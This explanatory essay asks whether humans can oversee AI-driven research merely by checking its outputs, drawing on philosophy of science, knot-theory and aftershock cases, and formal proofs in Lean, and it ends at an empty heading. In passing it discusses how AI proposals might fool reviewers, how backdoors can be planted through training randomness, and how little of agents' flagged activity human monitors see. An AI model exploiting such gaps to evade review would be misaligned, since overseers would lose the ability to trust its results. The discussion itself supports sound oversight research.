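# Is checking AI-generated ideas enough for human oversight?

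## What are discovery and justification, and what is checking-only oversight?

Checking-only oversight is a way of supervising AI systems that do research. An AI system proposes hypotheses, methods or lines of work, and people test each proposal and accept or reject it. They do not suggest alternatives or see how the proposals arose. The *generator* is the person or AI system that makes a proposal, and the *checker* is the person or tool that decides whether to accept it.

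Whether such oversight is enough depends in part on whether it still matters where an idea came from once the idea has passed its tests. Many twentieth-century philosophers of science thought it didn't. They distinguished the *context of discovery*, the process by which someone arrives at an idea, from the *context of justification*, the tests, evidence and arguments that count for or against it.

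### Two kinds of question

The terms come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's book *Experience and Prediction* (1938). In *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, Larry Laudan reads Reichenbach as limiting the context of justification to what bears on whether a theory is true. On this reading, everything else, such as a hunch, a rivalry with another laboratory or a lucky accident, belongs to the context of discovery, which psychologists and anthropologists may study.

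Karl Popper separated discovery from justification more sharply. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959), he granted that psychologists might take a great interest in how a new idea occurs to someone, but he called the matter "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes the passage at length. The logician, in Popper's view, asks whether a statement can be justified or tested, and whether it depends on other statements or contradicts them. He borrowed Kant's terms for the contrast, *quid facti* (a question of fact) and *quid juris* (a question of right).

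The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal in 1865 that benzene's six carbon atoms form a ring. Twenty-five years later, he told an audience that the idea had come to him when he dozed off by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained experimental results, not because of the dream. For example, replacing one of benzene's hydrogen atoms with chlorine gives the same compound whichever atom is replaced, and replacing two gives one of exactly three compounds. Some historians doubt that Kekulé had the dream, but the evidence for the ring doesn't depend on it.

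Reichenbach's distinction separates how someone reached an idea from whether the reasons for it are good. His two contexts were "not different temporal stages", as Laudan puts it, so they don't correspond to the dream and the later test in the story. Most later philosophers have agreed with Reichenbach on this. A chemist might drop a candidate structure halfway through an afternoon because it would yield too many compounds. That she dropped it, and when, is part of how she reached her idea. Whether her reason was a good one is a question about justification, and anyone can assess it without knowing anything about her afternoon.

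Jarrett Leplin (1987) argues in *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification* that if the context of justification concerns only the approval an idea is *entitled* to, then descriptions of how people actually evaluate ideas belong to the context of discovery too. Applied to oversight, this means that a checker's signature is one more event in a proposal's history and cannot settle whether the proposal deserved it.

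### From good methods to tested consequences

Many of the founders of modern science saw less of a gap between finding a claim and justifying it. According to Thomas Nickles's *Discovery, logic of* (1998), Bacon, Descartes and Newton claimed to have step-by-step methods for generating new truths. They treated reaching a claim by the correct method as close to logically deriving it, and as the strongest support the claim could have. Philosophers now call this *generative justification*, meaning that the way someone produced a claim is itself a reason to believe it. Bacon, for instance, told investigators to record in tables where a phenomenon is present and where it is absent, evaluate the tables, and refine the result with further trials.

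An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts Newton with his contemporary Christiaan Huygens on this point. Newton wanted to deduce propositions from the phenomena, which he thought made them more secure than testing their consequences would. Huygens's approach was to establish a proposition by working out its consequences and comparing them with observation and experiment. This is called *consequentialist justification* (the name is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics). It allows the proposition to come from any source, including a guess.

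Huygens's side won, though accounts of how it won differ. According to Nickles, by the middle of the nineteenth century the method of hypothesis, which lets scientists conjecture first and test afterwards, was replacing the logic of discovery as the official method of science because it was more flexible and gave theory more room. In his account, Popper and most of the logical positivists completed the change in the twentieth century, and discovery was then treated as a matter of anecdote and psychology.

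Laudan (1980), in *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?*, gives two reasons. Scientists had begun to theorise about unobservable things, such as atoms and ethers, and no procedure for generalising from observations could produce those theories. Philosophers were also giving up infallibilism, the demand that scientific knowledge be certain. While they sought certainty, they had reason to look for a method of discovery that guaranteed truth. Once a theory had only to be probable and open to correction, testing its consequences could support it, and a logic of discovery was no longer needed.

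Laudan also finds humor in how poorly the main figures fit the positions they are known for. Norwood Hanson championed a logic of discovery, but the method he offered was for evaluating hypotheses. Reichenbach thought discovery was of no philosophical interest, yet he championed a rule for finding regularities in nature. Popper titled his book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* but denied in it that such a logic exists.

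The change was probably less tidy than either account suggests, and looks more like a slow shift of emphasis than the replacement of one doctrine by its opposite. According to the Stanford entry, later historians have found consequentialist ideas throughout the eighteenth century. They have also found that the early champions of generative methods were more pragmatic than their reputation, and expected "moral certainty" from their methods, which is well short of proof.

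In the 1980s Nickles revived generative justification in a weaker form, as "discoverability". To justify a claim this way, a scientist shows that researchers could have derived it from established results if they had known what scientists know now. The derivation need not follow the path anyone actually took, so people can attempt one for an AI-generated claim even if nobody could follow how the AI reached it. Someone can therefore favor generative justification without insisting on observing the AI's process.

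Some philosophers, including Laudan, put a third context, *pursuit*, between discovery and justification. In this context, people choose which ideas are worth further work before anyone has established them. Others count this choice as an early part of justification, but on either view someone has to make it.

### A laboratory that only checks

Checking-only oversight applies the consequentialist view to supervision. On this view, a claim's merit depends only on how its consequences fare in tests, so a supervisor who has run the tests has examined everything that bears on its merit and doesn't need to oversee the system that generated it.

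Popper's philosophy does not automatically apply to supervision, though, because he was defining what a logician of science should study, not advising laboratory directors. He also meant the tests that an idea *ought* to face, whereas a laboratory can run only those it can think of and has the resources for.

Imagine a laboratory that develops electrolytes, the materials that carry charge between the two ends of a battery. Every Monday an AI system delivers fifty recipes, each with a predicted conductivity and working life. Robots mix the recipes and measure them. On Friday three chemists compare the measurements with the predictions, look at the results of a fire test, and mark each recipe "accept" or "reject". The chemists never add recipes of their own. They do not see the AI system's *reasoning trace*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and they could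 not explain why the system proposed these fifty recipes.

The Friday meeting could serve at least three purposes, and people who argue about oversight often have different ones in mind.

One is that the accepted claims are true, for example that recipe 31 conducts as well as the AI system predicted and does not catch fire. The case for checking is strongest here, because the measurements directly test the claim.

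Checking an idea also doesn't guarantee that people understand it. A recipe for a material can pass every test even if nobody involved knows why it works, when it will stop working, or what it implies about other materials. The Stanford entry raises a more general worry: if humans can't understand how machine learning works, it is unclear what entitles anyone to say that it has produced knowledge or understanding.

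The remaining aim is for people to decide where the research goes. Suppose the public body that funds the laboratory wants sodium batteries, because sodium is plentiful, but every week all fifty recipes use lithium. Even if every accepted recipe is as good as predicted and the chemists understand each one, the laboratory is still not doing what its funder wants.

Laudan's work on the aims of science gives a reason to separate a theory's truth from its other merits. He points out that scientists want more from a theory than truth. In the 1960s, cosmologists dropped the steady-state theory, which held that the universe has always looked much as it does now. According to Laudan, no observation had refuted the theory, but it did not explain the background radiation that researchers at Bell Labs had discovered.

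He supports the examples with an argument that scientists must want something besides truth. A broad theory implies countless narrow statements, each at least as likely to be true as the theory itself, yet scientists value the theory more.

Laudan's further claim, that breadth is no evidence of truth at all, is disputable. In the nineteenth century William Whewell argued that a theory which ties together different kinds of fact is bound to be true, and people still defend milder versions of that view. But even if breadth is some evidence of truth, the two remain separate aims. Statisticians recognise two kinds of error, accepting a false hypothesis and rejecting a true one. Laudan adds others, such as accepting a theory as explanatory when it explains nothing. The three chemists could eliminate both of the statisticians' errors and keep making the ones Laudan adds.

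### How much research AI systems now lead

The most detailed figures on how far practice has moved come from two AI companies and cover their own AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

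On the scale Anthropic used, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

To build the index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into a hierarchy of categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The 26% is therefore a share of work, as rated by the company's own AI. It does not measure how many of the ideas were Claude's, because whoever writes the high-level prompt has already chosen the question.

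Anthropic also reported that its monitoring software picks out roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of the highest priority go to a human reviewer. This monitoring covers how agents behave on the company's systems, not whether their findings are correct, but it gives an idea of how little of the agents' activity people see.

OpenAI instead measures how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them without a human stepping in. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. Rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A person had already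 decided that the tasks were worth doing, so the rates are evidence about delegation but hardly any evidence about who sets the direction of research.

Neither company has reached checking-only oversight. OpenAI wrote in an earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier determined which tasks had succeeded, so AI was already doing part of the checking.

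METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar view of Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI that helps researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this assessment.

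## Why might it not matter how an AI came up with an idea?

The strongest case for checking-only oversight has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a claim deserves acceptance depends on the evidence and arguments for it, not on how anyone came up with it.
2. People can test a claim completely without knowing how it arose.
3. A test is equally reliable whoever or whatever proposed the claim.
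4. Oversight of research succeeds if the claims that people accept are true.
5. So people who test every claim lose nothing that matters for oversight when they can't see how an AI system came up with it.

Popper and Reichenbach defended the premise about evidence. The other three premises are about tests and the purpose of oversight. Someone could accept everything Popper wrote about discovery and still doubt them.

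### A network's hint and a theorem about knots

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, asks when it matters that nobody can follow how a neural network gets from input to output. Philosophers call this *opacity*. Anyone can read the numbers inside a network, but they don't correspond to anything in the world that would let a person follow its reasoning.

Duede argues that whether a network's opacity matters depends on how scientists use its output. If they treat the output as a finding in its own right, as a doctor might treat a network's diagnosis, opacity matters because nobody can assess the reasons for the finding, which lie inside the network. If they only use the output to decide where to look, and then support what they find by other means, opacity doesn't affect whether the finding is justified.

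*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes the clearer of his two examples. A mathematical knot is a closed loop, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the *signature*. Others, such as volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and several mathematicians suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds.

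They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometry. The network was right 78% of the time on knots it had not seen, compared with 25% for chance, so the two were probably linked. The team then measured how strongly each geometric input affected the network's errors. Three inputs stood out, and a second network that received only those three did equally well. The mathematicians combined the three into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, which was roughly twice the signature and predicted it as accurately as the original network had.

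They then conjectured that for every hyperbolic knot K (one whose surrounding space has a certain curved geometry), the volume limits the gap between the slope and twice the signature σ:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The team built counterexamples, and then found a bound that also involves the injectivity radius, inj(K), which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part:

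|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) prove the revised bound in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. They also prove that no fixed multiple of the volume is enough by itself.

The proof doesn't rely on the network, so distrusting neural networks is no reason to doubt the theorem. The team did measure the effect of each input, which could count as looking inside the network. Duede replies that this step concerned only the inputs, whose meaning everyone already knew, and that the team could have found the best ones by trying different combinations. That seems right, since there were about a dozen inputs and so only about 220 ways to choose three.

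The false conjecture shows how hard it is to test a claim completely. The team's general collections held about 2.7 million knots, and a checker who relied on samples like these would have accepted the conjecture. To refute it, the mathematicians needed some idea of where it might fail, and they constructed about 36,000 knots of a special kind. A proof covers every hyperbolic knot, including the ones nobody thought to try. In the same paper, the team confirmed a formula about symmetric groups in about three million cases and still called it a conjecture.

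People also did much more than check the AI's output in the knot project. The computer scientist Ernest Davis divides the project into eleven steps in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) and finds that only two used machine learning. People chose the candidate invariants, defined the slope, formed both conjectures, suspected that the original one might fail, and proved the revised one. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have revealed the same pattern, though he grants that the network contributed more to the work on symmetric groups. The case supports Duede's claim that an opaque tool can lead people to something they can then prove. It doesn't show that the project would have worked if people had only accepted or rejected the network's output, because that output was a list of predicted signatures, which nobody could have accepted as a theorem.

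### A network's hint about earthquakes

Duede's other example comes from seismology, where ideas can't be checked by proof. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues tried to predict where aftershocks will happen. They divided the ground around each main earthquake into cells. For each cell, they gave a neural network twelve numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress there, and the network estimated the chance of at least one aftershock.

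The team scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen cell with an aftershock above a randomly chosen cell without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The network scored 0.85, while the standard theory, which uses a quantity called Coulomb failure stress, scored 0.58.

On Duede's account, the researchers learned from the gap that a better theory was possible. They compared the network's map of probabilities with maps of known physical quantities, and found that three measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Geophysicists could then judge a theory built on those measures without knowing whether the network represents them internally. They would ask, as usual, whether the theory fits known physics, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory.

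Mignan and Broccardo dispute how much the network contributed in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (2019). They point out that members of the same team had already reported scores of about 0.85 for the same stress measures in 2017, without the network. They also matched the network's performance with a formula that has two adjustable numbers instead of the network's 13,451. Another simple formula, based on a cell's distance from the rupture and how far the fault had slipped, scored 0.86. In *Forecasting aftershocks* (2019), Mignan adds that seismologists already accepted that aftershocks become sparser with distance. He suspects the Coulomb theory scored badly only because of how the team modelled the stress in the surrounding region, though he calls this speculation.

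Brendan Meade, one of the network's creators, replied that being able to approximate the network with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019).

Duede's point about justification holds despite the dispute. Researchers can test the stress measures directly against real aftershocks, as they had done in 2017, so they never needed the network to justify those measures. His claim that the network supplied new physical insight looks much weaker.

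The episode also counts against the premise that oversight succeeds whenever the accepted claims are true. The network may well have beaten the Coulomb theory by a wide margin, but a checker who confirmed both scores would still not have learned that distance and slip do just as well as the network, because the test didn't include that comparison. The checker also wouldn't have learned from the scores how rough the predictions were. Of the cells that the network gave at least an even chance of an aftershock, only 5.4% had one, the same share as for the simple formulas.

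### When an idea's origin is evidence

Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, bases a rule for scientists on the distinction between discovery and justification. They may use black-box AI, meaning systems whose workings nobody can explain, to come up with ideas, but should not use it to test or justify those ideas.

Mizrahi defends the permissive half of the rule by appealing to the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as settling whether it is true. The logician Wesley Salmon's example is dismissing relativity because Einstein was Jewish. The philosopher Ronald Giere has suggested that Reichenbach had such cases in mind and wanted a theory of knowledge that left no room for a distinction between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. Rejecting an idea merely because a machine produced it would be the same kind of mistake, and Mizrahi warns that so would accepting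 it because "the computer said so."

He concedes, however, that an idea's origin sometimes bears on whether the idea is true, and says people should then assess the origin "as part of the justification for that idea". By this standard, Kekulé's dream does not help justify his idea, because dreams are an unreliable guide to molecules.

On this view, a checker may still need to know where an idea came from, because otherwise she can't tell whether its origin bears on its truth. Suppose that in the battery laboratory, the AI system's predictions agree closely with a table of past measurements. The agreement is good evidence that the system predicts well if it had never seen the table, but shows very little if its developers had trained it on the table, even though the predictions and the table are identical in both cases.

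The data scientist Rajiv Shah made this kind of complaint about the aftershock network. He argued that it had *data leakage*, in which information from the test data reaches a model during its development and inflates its score. He thought one sign of this was that the network did better on the test data than on its training data, which is unusual. As Synced reports, the journal *Nature* declined to issue a correction and told Shah that the researchers mainly wanted insight into the natural world, not "details of the algorithm design". DeVries and Meade said his concerns had no scientific foundation.

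Leakage probably made little difference to this result, because a formula with only two adjustable numbers scored just as well, and such a formula can hardly memorise earthquakes. Still, *Nature*'s answer is inadequate, because people who use a test score as evidence, even as evidence that a better theory is possible, need to know how the researchers built the model.

Mizrahi also suggests that when an idea comes from a black box, its origin is irrelevant to its justification because nobody can assess the process that produced it. That doesn't follow. Scientists can't cite a process they can't inspect as support for a claim, but the process may still affect how strongly their other evidence supports the claim.

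The restrictive half of his rule would exclude much automated checking. For example, the AI classifier that OpenAI used to decide which of its agents' tasks had succeeded is presumably a black box. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, defends the more permissive view that a reliable process can justify belief in its results even if it is opaque. He thinks scientists should evaluate the whole workflow, including both the AI model and the steps that use existing scientific knowledge to filter or qualify its outputs. For instance, AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, sometimes produces a detailed structure where none exists, but a good workflow can keep such errors out of later reasoning.

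Rathkopf's view allows for opaque checkers, but it gives only limited support to oversight that relies on checking alone. He says people can build these workflows only where they already have mature knowledge of the subject, so the filters will tend to be weakest for the most novel ideas. And if reliability belongs to the model and its filters together, a laboratory can't assume filters that work well for one model will work for the next.

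### Why people trust colleagues they can't see into

Someone who thinks checking ideas is enough might argue that people are opaque too. Nobody can trace the brain activity behind a colleague's conjecture, yet science still makes progress.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that science works because social pressures constrain what researchers tell each other. Researchers whose explanations turn out to be unreliable lose their reputations, and those who commit misconduct face sanctions and can lose their place in the scientific community. Colleagues can also challenge their assumptions and ask for clarification. In Mo's view, AI agents face none of these constraints, because they have no reputation to protect, nobody can sanction them, and their answers to questions may not reflect how they reached a result.

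If Mo is right, a test's reliability may depend on who proposed the claim. A journal referee, for example, seldom reruns a paper's experiments. She takes much of what the authors report on trust, partly because they would face consequences for making it up. If an AI agent wrote the paper, she could read it just as carefully and have less reason to believe it.

Mo probably overstates the contrast between human researchers and AI models. A laboratory can record how often a model's results hold up and stop using a model that does badly. That record is informative even if the model has no stake in it, just as people can trust a thermometer that has nothing to lose. The constraints on human researchers are also weaker than Mo suggests. She cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results, even though the original researchers had careers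 to protect and colleagues who could question them.

A better reply to Mo is that some tests require no trust in the proposer. Anyone with the right training can check a proof line by line, and a computer can check some proofs. Mo accepts this for the knot theorem, where she says the proof made the network's opacity irrelevant. She proposes recorded workflows for fields that have no proofs.

Experiments can sometimes serve the same purpose. In the battery laboratory, the chemists can measure a recipe's conductivity themselves instead of relying on the AI system. But they can't test a predicted working life of ten years by Friday. They could run the battery hot for a few days and extrapolate, but that assumes heat only speeds up ordinary wear. If that assumption came from the AI system, they would be relying on the system again.

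Replication helps against flukes and invented results, but not against an error that both experiments share. Mo imagines a biology laboratory where an AI system suggests 10,000 variants of a compound, and 100 of them (1%) exploit quirks in the dataset rather than real biology. Repeating the analysis on the same data would confirm all 100 mistakes. New measurements might expose them if the new equipment didn't produce the same quirks.

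### What the argument needs

Checking AI-generated ideas is enough for oversight under three conditions. The check must cover the whole claim, including cases that nobody thought to sample. A pass must be equally good evidence whether the proposal came from a careful colleague or an AI system. And the only purpose of oversight must be to find out whether the claim is true, which wasn't so for the public body that wanted sodium batteries and got lithium ones. Checking a proof comes close to meeting all three conditions when mathematicians chose to work on the theorem themselves and only want to know whether it is true.

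## Is checking an idea easier than producing it?

Even a good check saves an overseer little work unless it takes less effort than doing the research. Many people who want AI systems to take over research assume that checking takes much less effort. Sudoku shows why this assumption is appealing. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues haven't changed. The checker doesn't need to be good at Sudoku or to know whether the solver reasoned or guessed.

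### What complexity theory implies about research

Sudoku on grids of any size belongs to *NP*, the class of yes-or-no questions (such as "does this puzzle have a solution?") for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can quickly answer without any such evidence. Every question in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP). If they are right, some solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

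Nobody has proved that checking an idea is easier than producing it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons to believe it. The first is that many people have looked for a fast way to solve the hardest problems in NP and failed, which the post describes as "not mathematical evidence". The second, which the post treats as more compelling but still not a proof, is that a fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

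Even if P ≠ NP, this implies little about research. It concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, so we can't use it to work out how much effort a particular problem takes. It also covers only questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, in general, that one has *no* solution. Many important research claims are similarly negative, such as the claim that a drug has no serious side effects or that a program has no security hole. The false conjecture about knots was also negative, because it ruled out exceptions.

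The rules of Sudoku also define exactly what counts as a solution. Nobody has written such rules for what makes a hypothesis promising or an experiment well chosen, so P ≠ NP doesn't apply to judging either one.

### Leike's argument and its critics

The best-known argument that checking an idea is easier than producing it comes from Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that people don't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build an AI system that is good enough at alignment research and concentrate on evaluating its output, because "evaluation is easier than generation".

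Besides P ≠ NP, he gives everyday examples of checking being easier than producing. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. He also lists exceptions, such as nutritional supplements, which buyers can't test without laboratory equipment, and many poor products are sold. Another is encryption, since it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

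Leike's most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had separate committees judge the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of their accept-or-reject decisions. But the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two committees that each picked a quarter at random would still agree a little over 60% of the time. Two committees can also agree because they made the same mistake. And reviewers save many of those 1,000 hours by trusting the reported experiments.

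Leike doesn't think his examples settle whether checking alignment research is easier than producing it. He points out that someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Reviewers can't test code by running it if it might be dangerous, and rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. But he argues that if checking were no easier than producing, human research would face the same problem, because a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else.

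John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had objected to an earlier version of the argument. He pointed out that selecting proposals because they look good to reviewers also selects for ones that fool reviewers. He also argued that evaluation is easy only in fields with precise formulations of what they study, such as mathematics and physics, and that alignment research doesn't have these yet. One reply is that people can recognise a good formulation more easily than they can invent one, which seems right, but somebody still has to propose the formulation first.

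In human research, sound proposals may have less trouble convincing people than Leike fears, because unsound ones easily convince people too. In cryptography, once researchers knew which attacks a cipher must withstand, checking a new cipher against them was easier than designing one. But learning about those attacks had probably taken much more work than designing the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher used all over the world. Even now, nobody has proved that this cipher is secure.

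Much of the disagreement is about how much easier it is to evaluate research than to produce it, which depends heavily on the kind of research. Evaluation could be somewhat easier and still be too hard to do reliably. In psychology, for example, many researchers read influential papers and built on them for years before attempts to replicate the findings failed.

### Proofs that a computer can check

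Formal proof is the easiest kind of research to check. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems can't yet do natural science on their own. It doesn't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, because a proof assistant either verifies a result or returns a detailed error within seconds.

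On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about how much harder solving is than checking. ETH concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies all of them. Anyone can check a proposed choice by going down the list. With n letters there are 2ⁿ choices to try, and the hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant c > 0 every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

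As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves a puzzle with n letters and m conditions in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

where O(…) hides constant factors. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. So whatever c is, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps, and the hypothesis is false.

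OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic then released its own refutation. By October 28, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. Fortnow had not verified the original proof himself, but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. A month after the announcement, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

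This is good evidence for the asymmetry. Researchers had studied the hypothesis since 1999 without refuting it, and once they had a refutation, they needed only days to find simpler ones. But the result also weakens one reason for believing P ≠ NP, because people had also failed to find a fundamentally faster method for 3-SAT even though one existed. P ≠ NP remains open, and Fortnow stresses that the algorithm gives nothing new for other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route for a travelling salesman.

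People may also want to know more about a proof than whether it is correct. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large an input must be before the algorithm does better than trying every possibility, which OpenAI's paper doesn't state. The version that attains the stated bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters and conditions, and no computer could store an input of that size. The theorem is true and important, but it won't help anyone solve a puzzle faster. Someone checking only whether the proof was valid would have had no reason to find this out.

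Writing a proof in Lean takes work as well, although AI systems now do much of it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

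Some steps are hard to formalise because they are so obvious. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of showing that a computer can combine some strings of bits in a reasonable time. He had left this step out of an earlier explanation because no reader would doubt it, yet it is very complicated to prove in Lean. He had been wondering why OpenAI's proof of a major result about memory-limited computation had no Lean version, but OpenAI released one before he published the post, and he suggested that readers might ignore it entirely.

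When a proof has no formal version, even mathematicians sometimes give up on checking it. OpenAI released 712 papers on October 6, 2026, and readers complained that they were badly written. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) points out that human proofs are often messy too. In it, Fortnow says he never fully understood some of the most famous results in his field. "Sometimes you have to trust the authors," he writes, along with others who have hopefully read the paper. As a student, he once spent many hours confirming every step of a handwritten proof. When he began to present it, his advisor asked for the intuition behind it instead, and he had none.

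Formal checking can also fix mistakes that people have missed. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) contains a proof that ChatGPT drafted and that Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, translated into Lean. The human authors noticed only afterwards that a step in the draft was wrong. This confused them because Lean had already accepted the finished proof. When they translated the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

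*LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for turning written proofs into Lean, reports that DeepMind graded 200 AI-generated candidate solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". It concludes that a complete Lean proof closes the gap between candidate solutions and correct ones. Lean would reject the solutions with faulty reasoning, but it would accept a correct solution to the wrong problem.

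### Proving the wrong statement

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. That statement is the check's *specification*, meaning exactly what it tests. Someone still has to decide whether the specification matches what people meant. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, makes the same point and adds that a result isn't necessarily new just because a proof assistant accepts it.

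Erdős problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers, shows how this can go wrong. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, which found a proof in Lean within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that "before everyone goes crazy", someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct.

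His caution was justified. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, and in two of them he had left out a key condition. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result, and Aristotle had proved this easy version. Its proof was valid, but nobody had noticed Erdős's mistake until an AI system took the statement literally.

Sometimes a problem has no definite statement. Erdős problem 728 was so vague that nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had proved one version, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that it was unclear whether this was the intended one. Two days later, Aristotle produced a further proof with help from another AI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, and the paper counts the problem as fully solved. Lean could verify each proof, but people had to decide which version of the problem was worth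 proving.

These cases are common enough that mathematicians have a word for them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public library of open problems in Lean, defines a *misformalization* as a formal statement that doesn't faithfully capture the intended one. This can happen when someone translates a clear problem badly, fills in a missing detail wrongly, or faithfully translates a mistaken source. A mistaken source is the hardest of these to fix for a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject. The library's maintainers periodically run AI systems on the statements, partly because a suspiciously easy proof can expose a misformalization.

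People usually deal with the problem by reading the statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI systems on 68 open conjectures, took 50 of its statements from that library and generated the other 18 with software. One of the test's authors reviewed each of the 18 to confirm that it matched the original problem. Szeider reviewed the Lean statement of OpenAI's refutation in the same way and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

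Reading a statement is still far less work than reading a proof. The three Lean proofs that *LeanMarathon* describes run from about 4,000 to 14,600 lines, and a person who trusts Lean can skip nearly all of those lines. So in formal mathematics, checking an idea remains easier than producing it, as long as someone who understands the subject reads the rest.

### Experiments are slower and settle less

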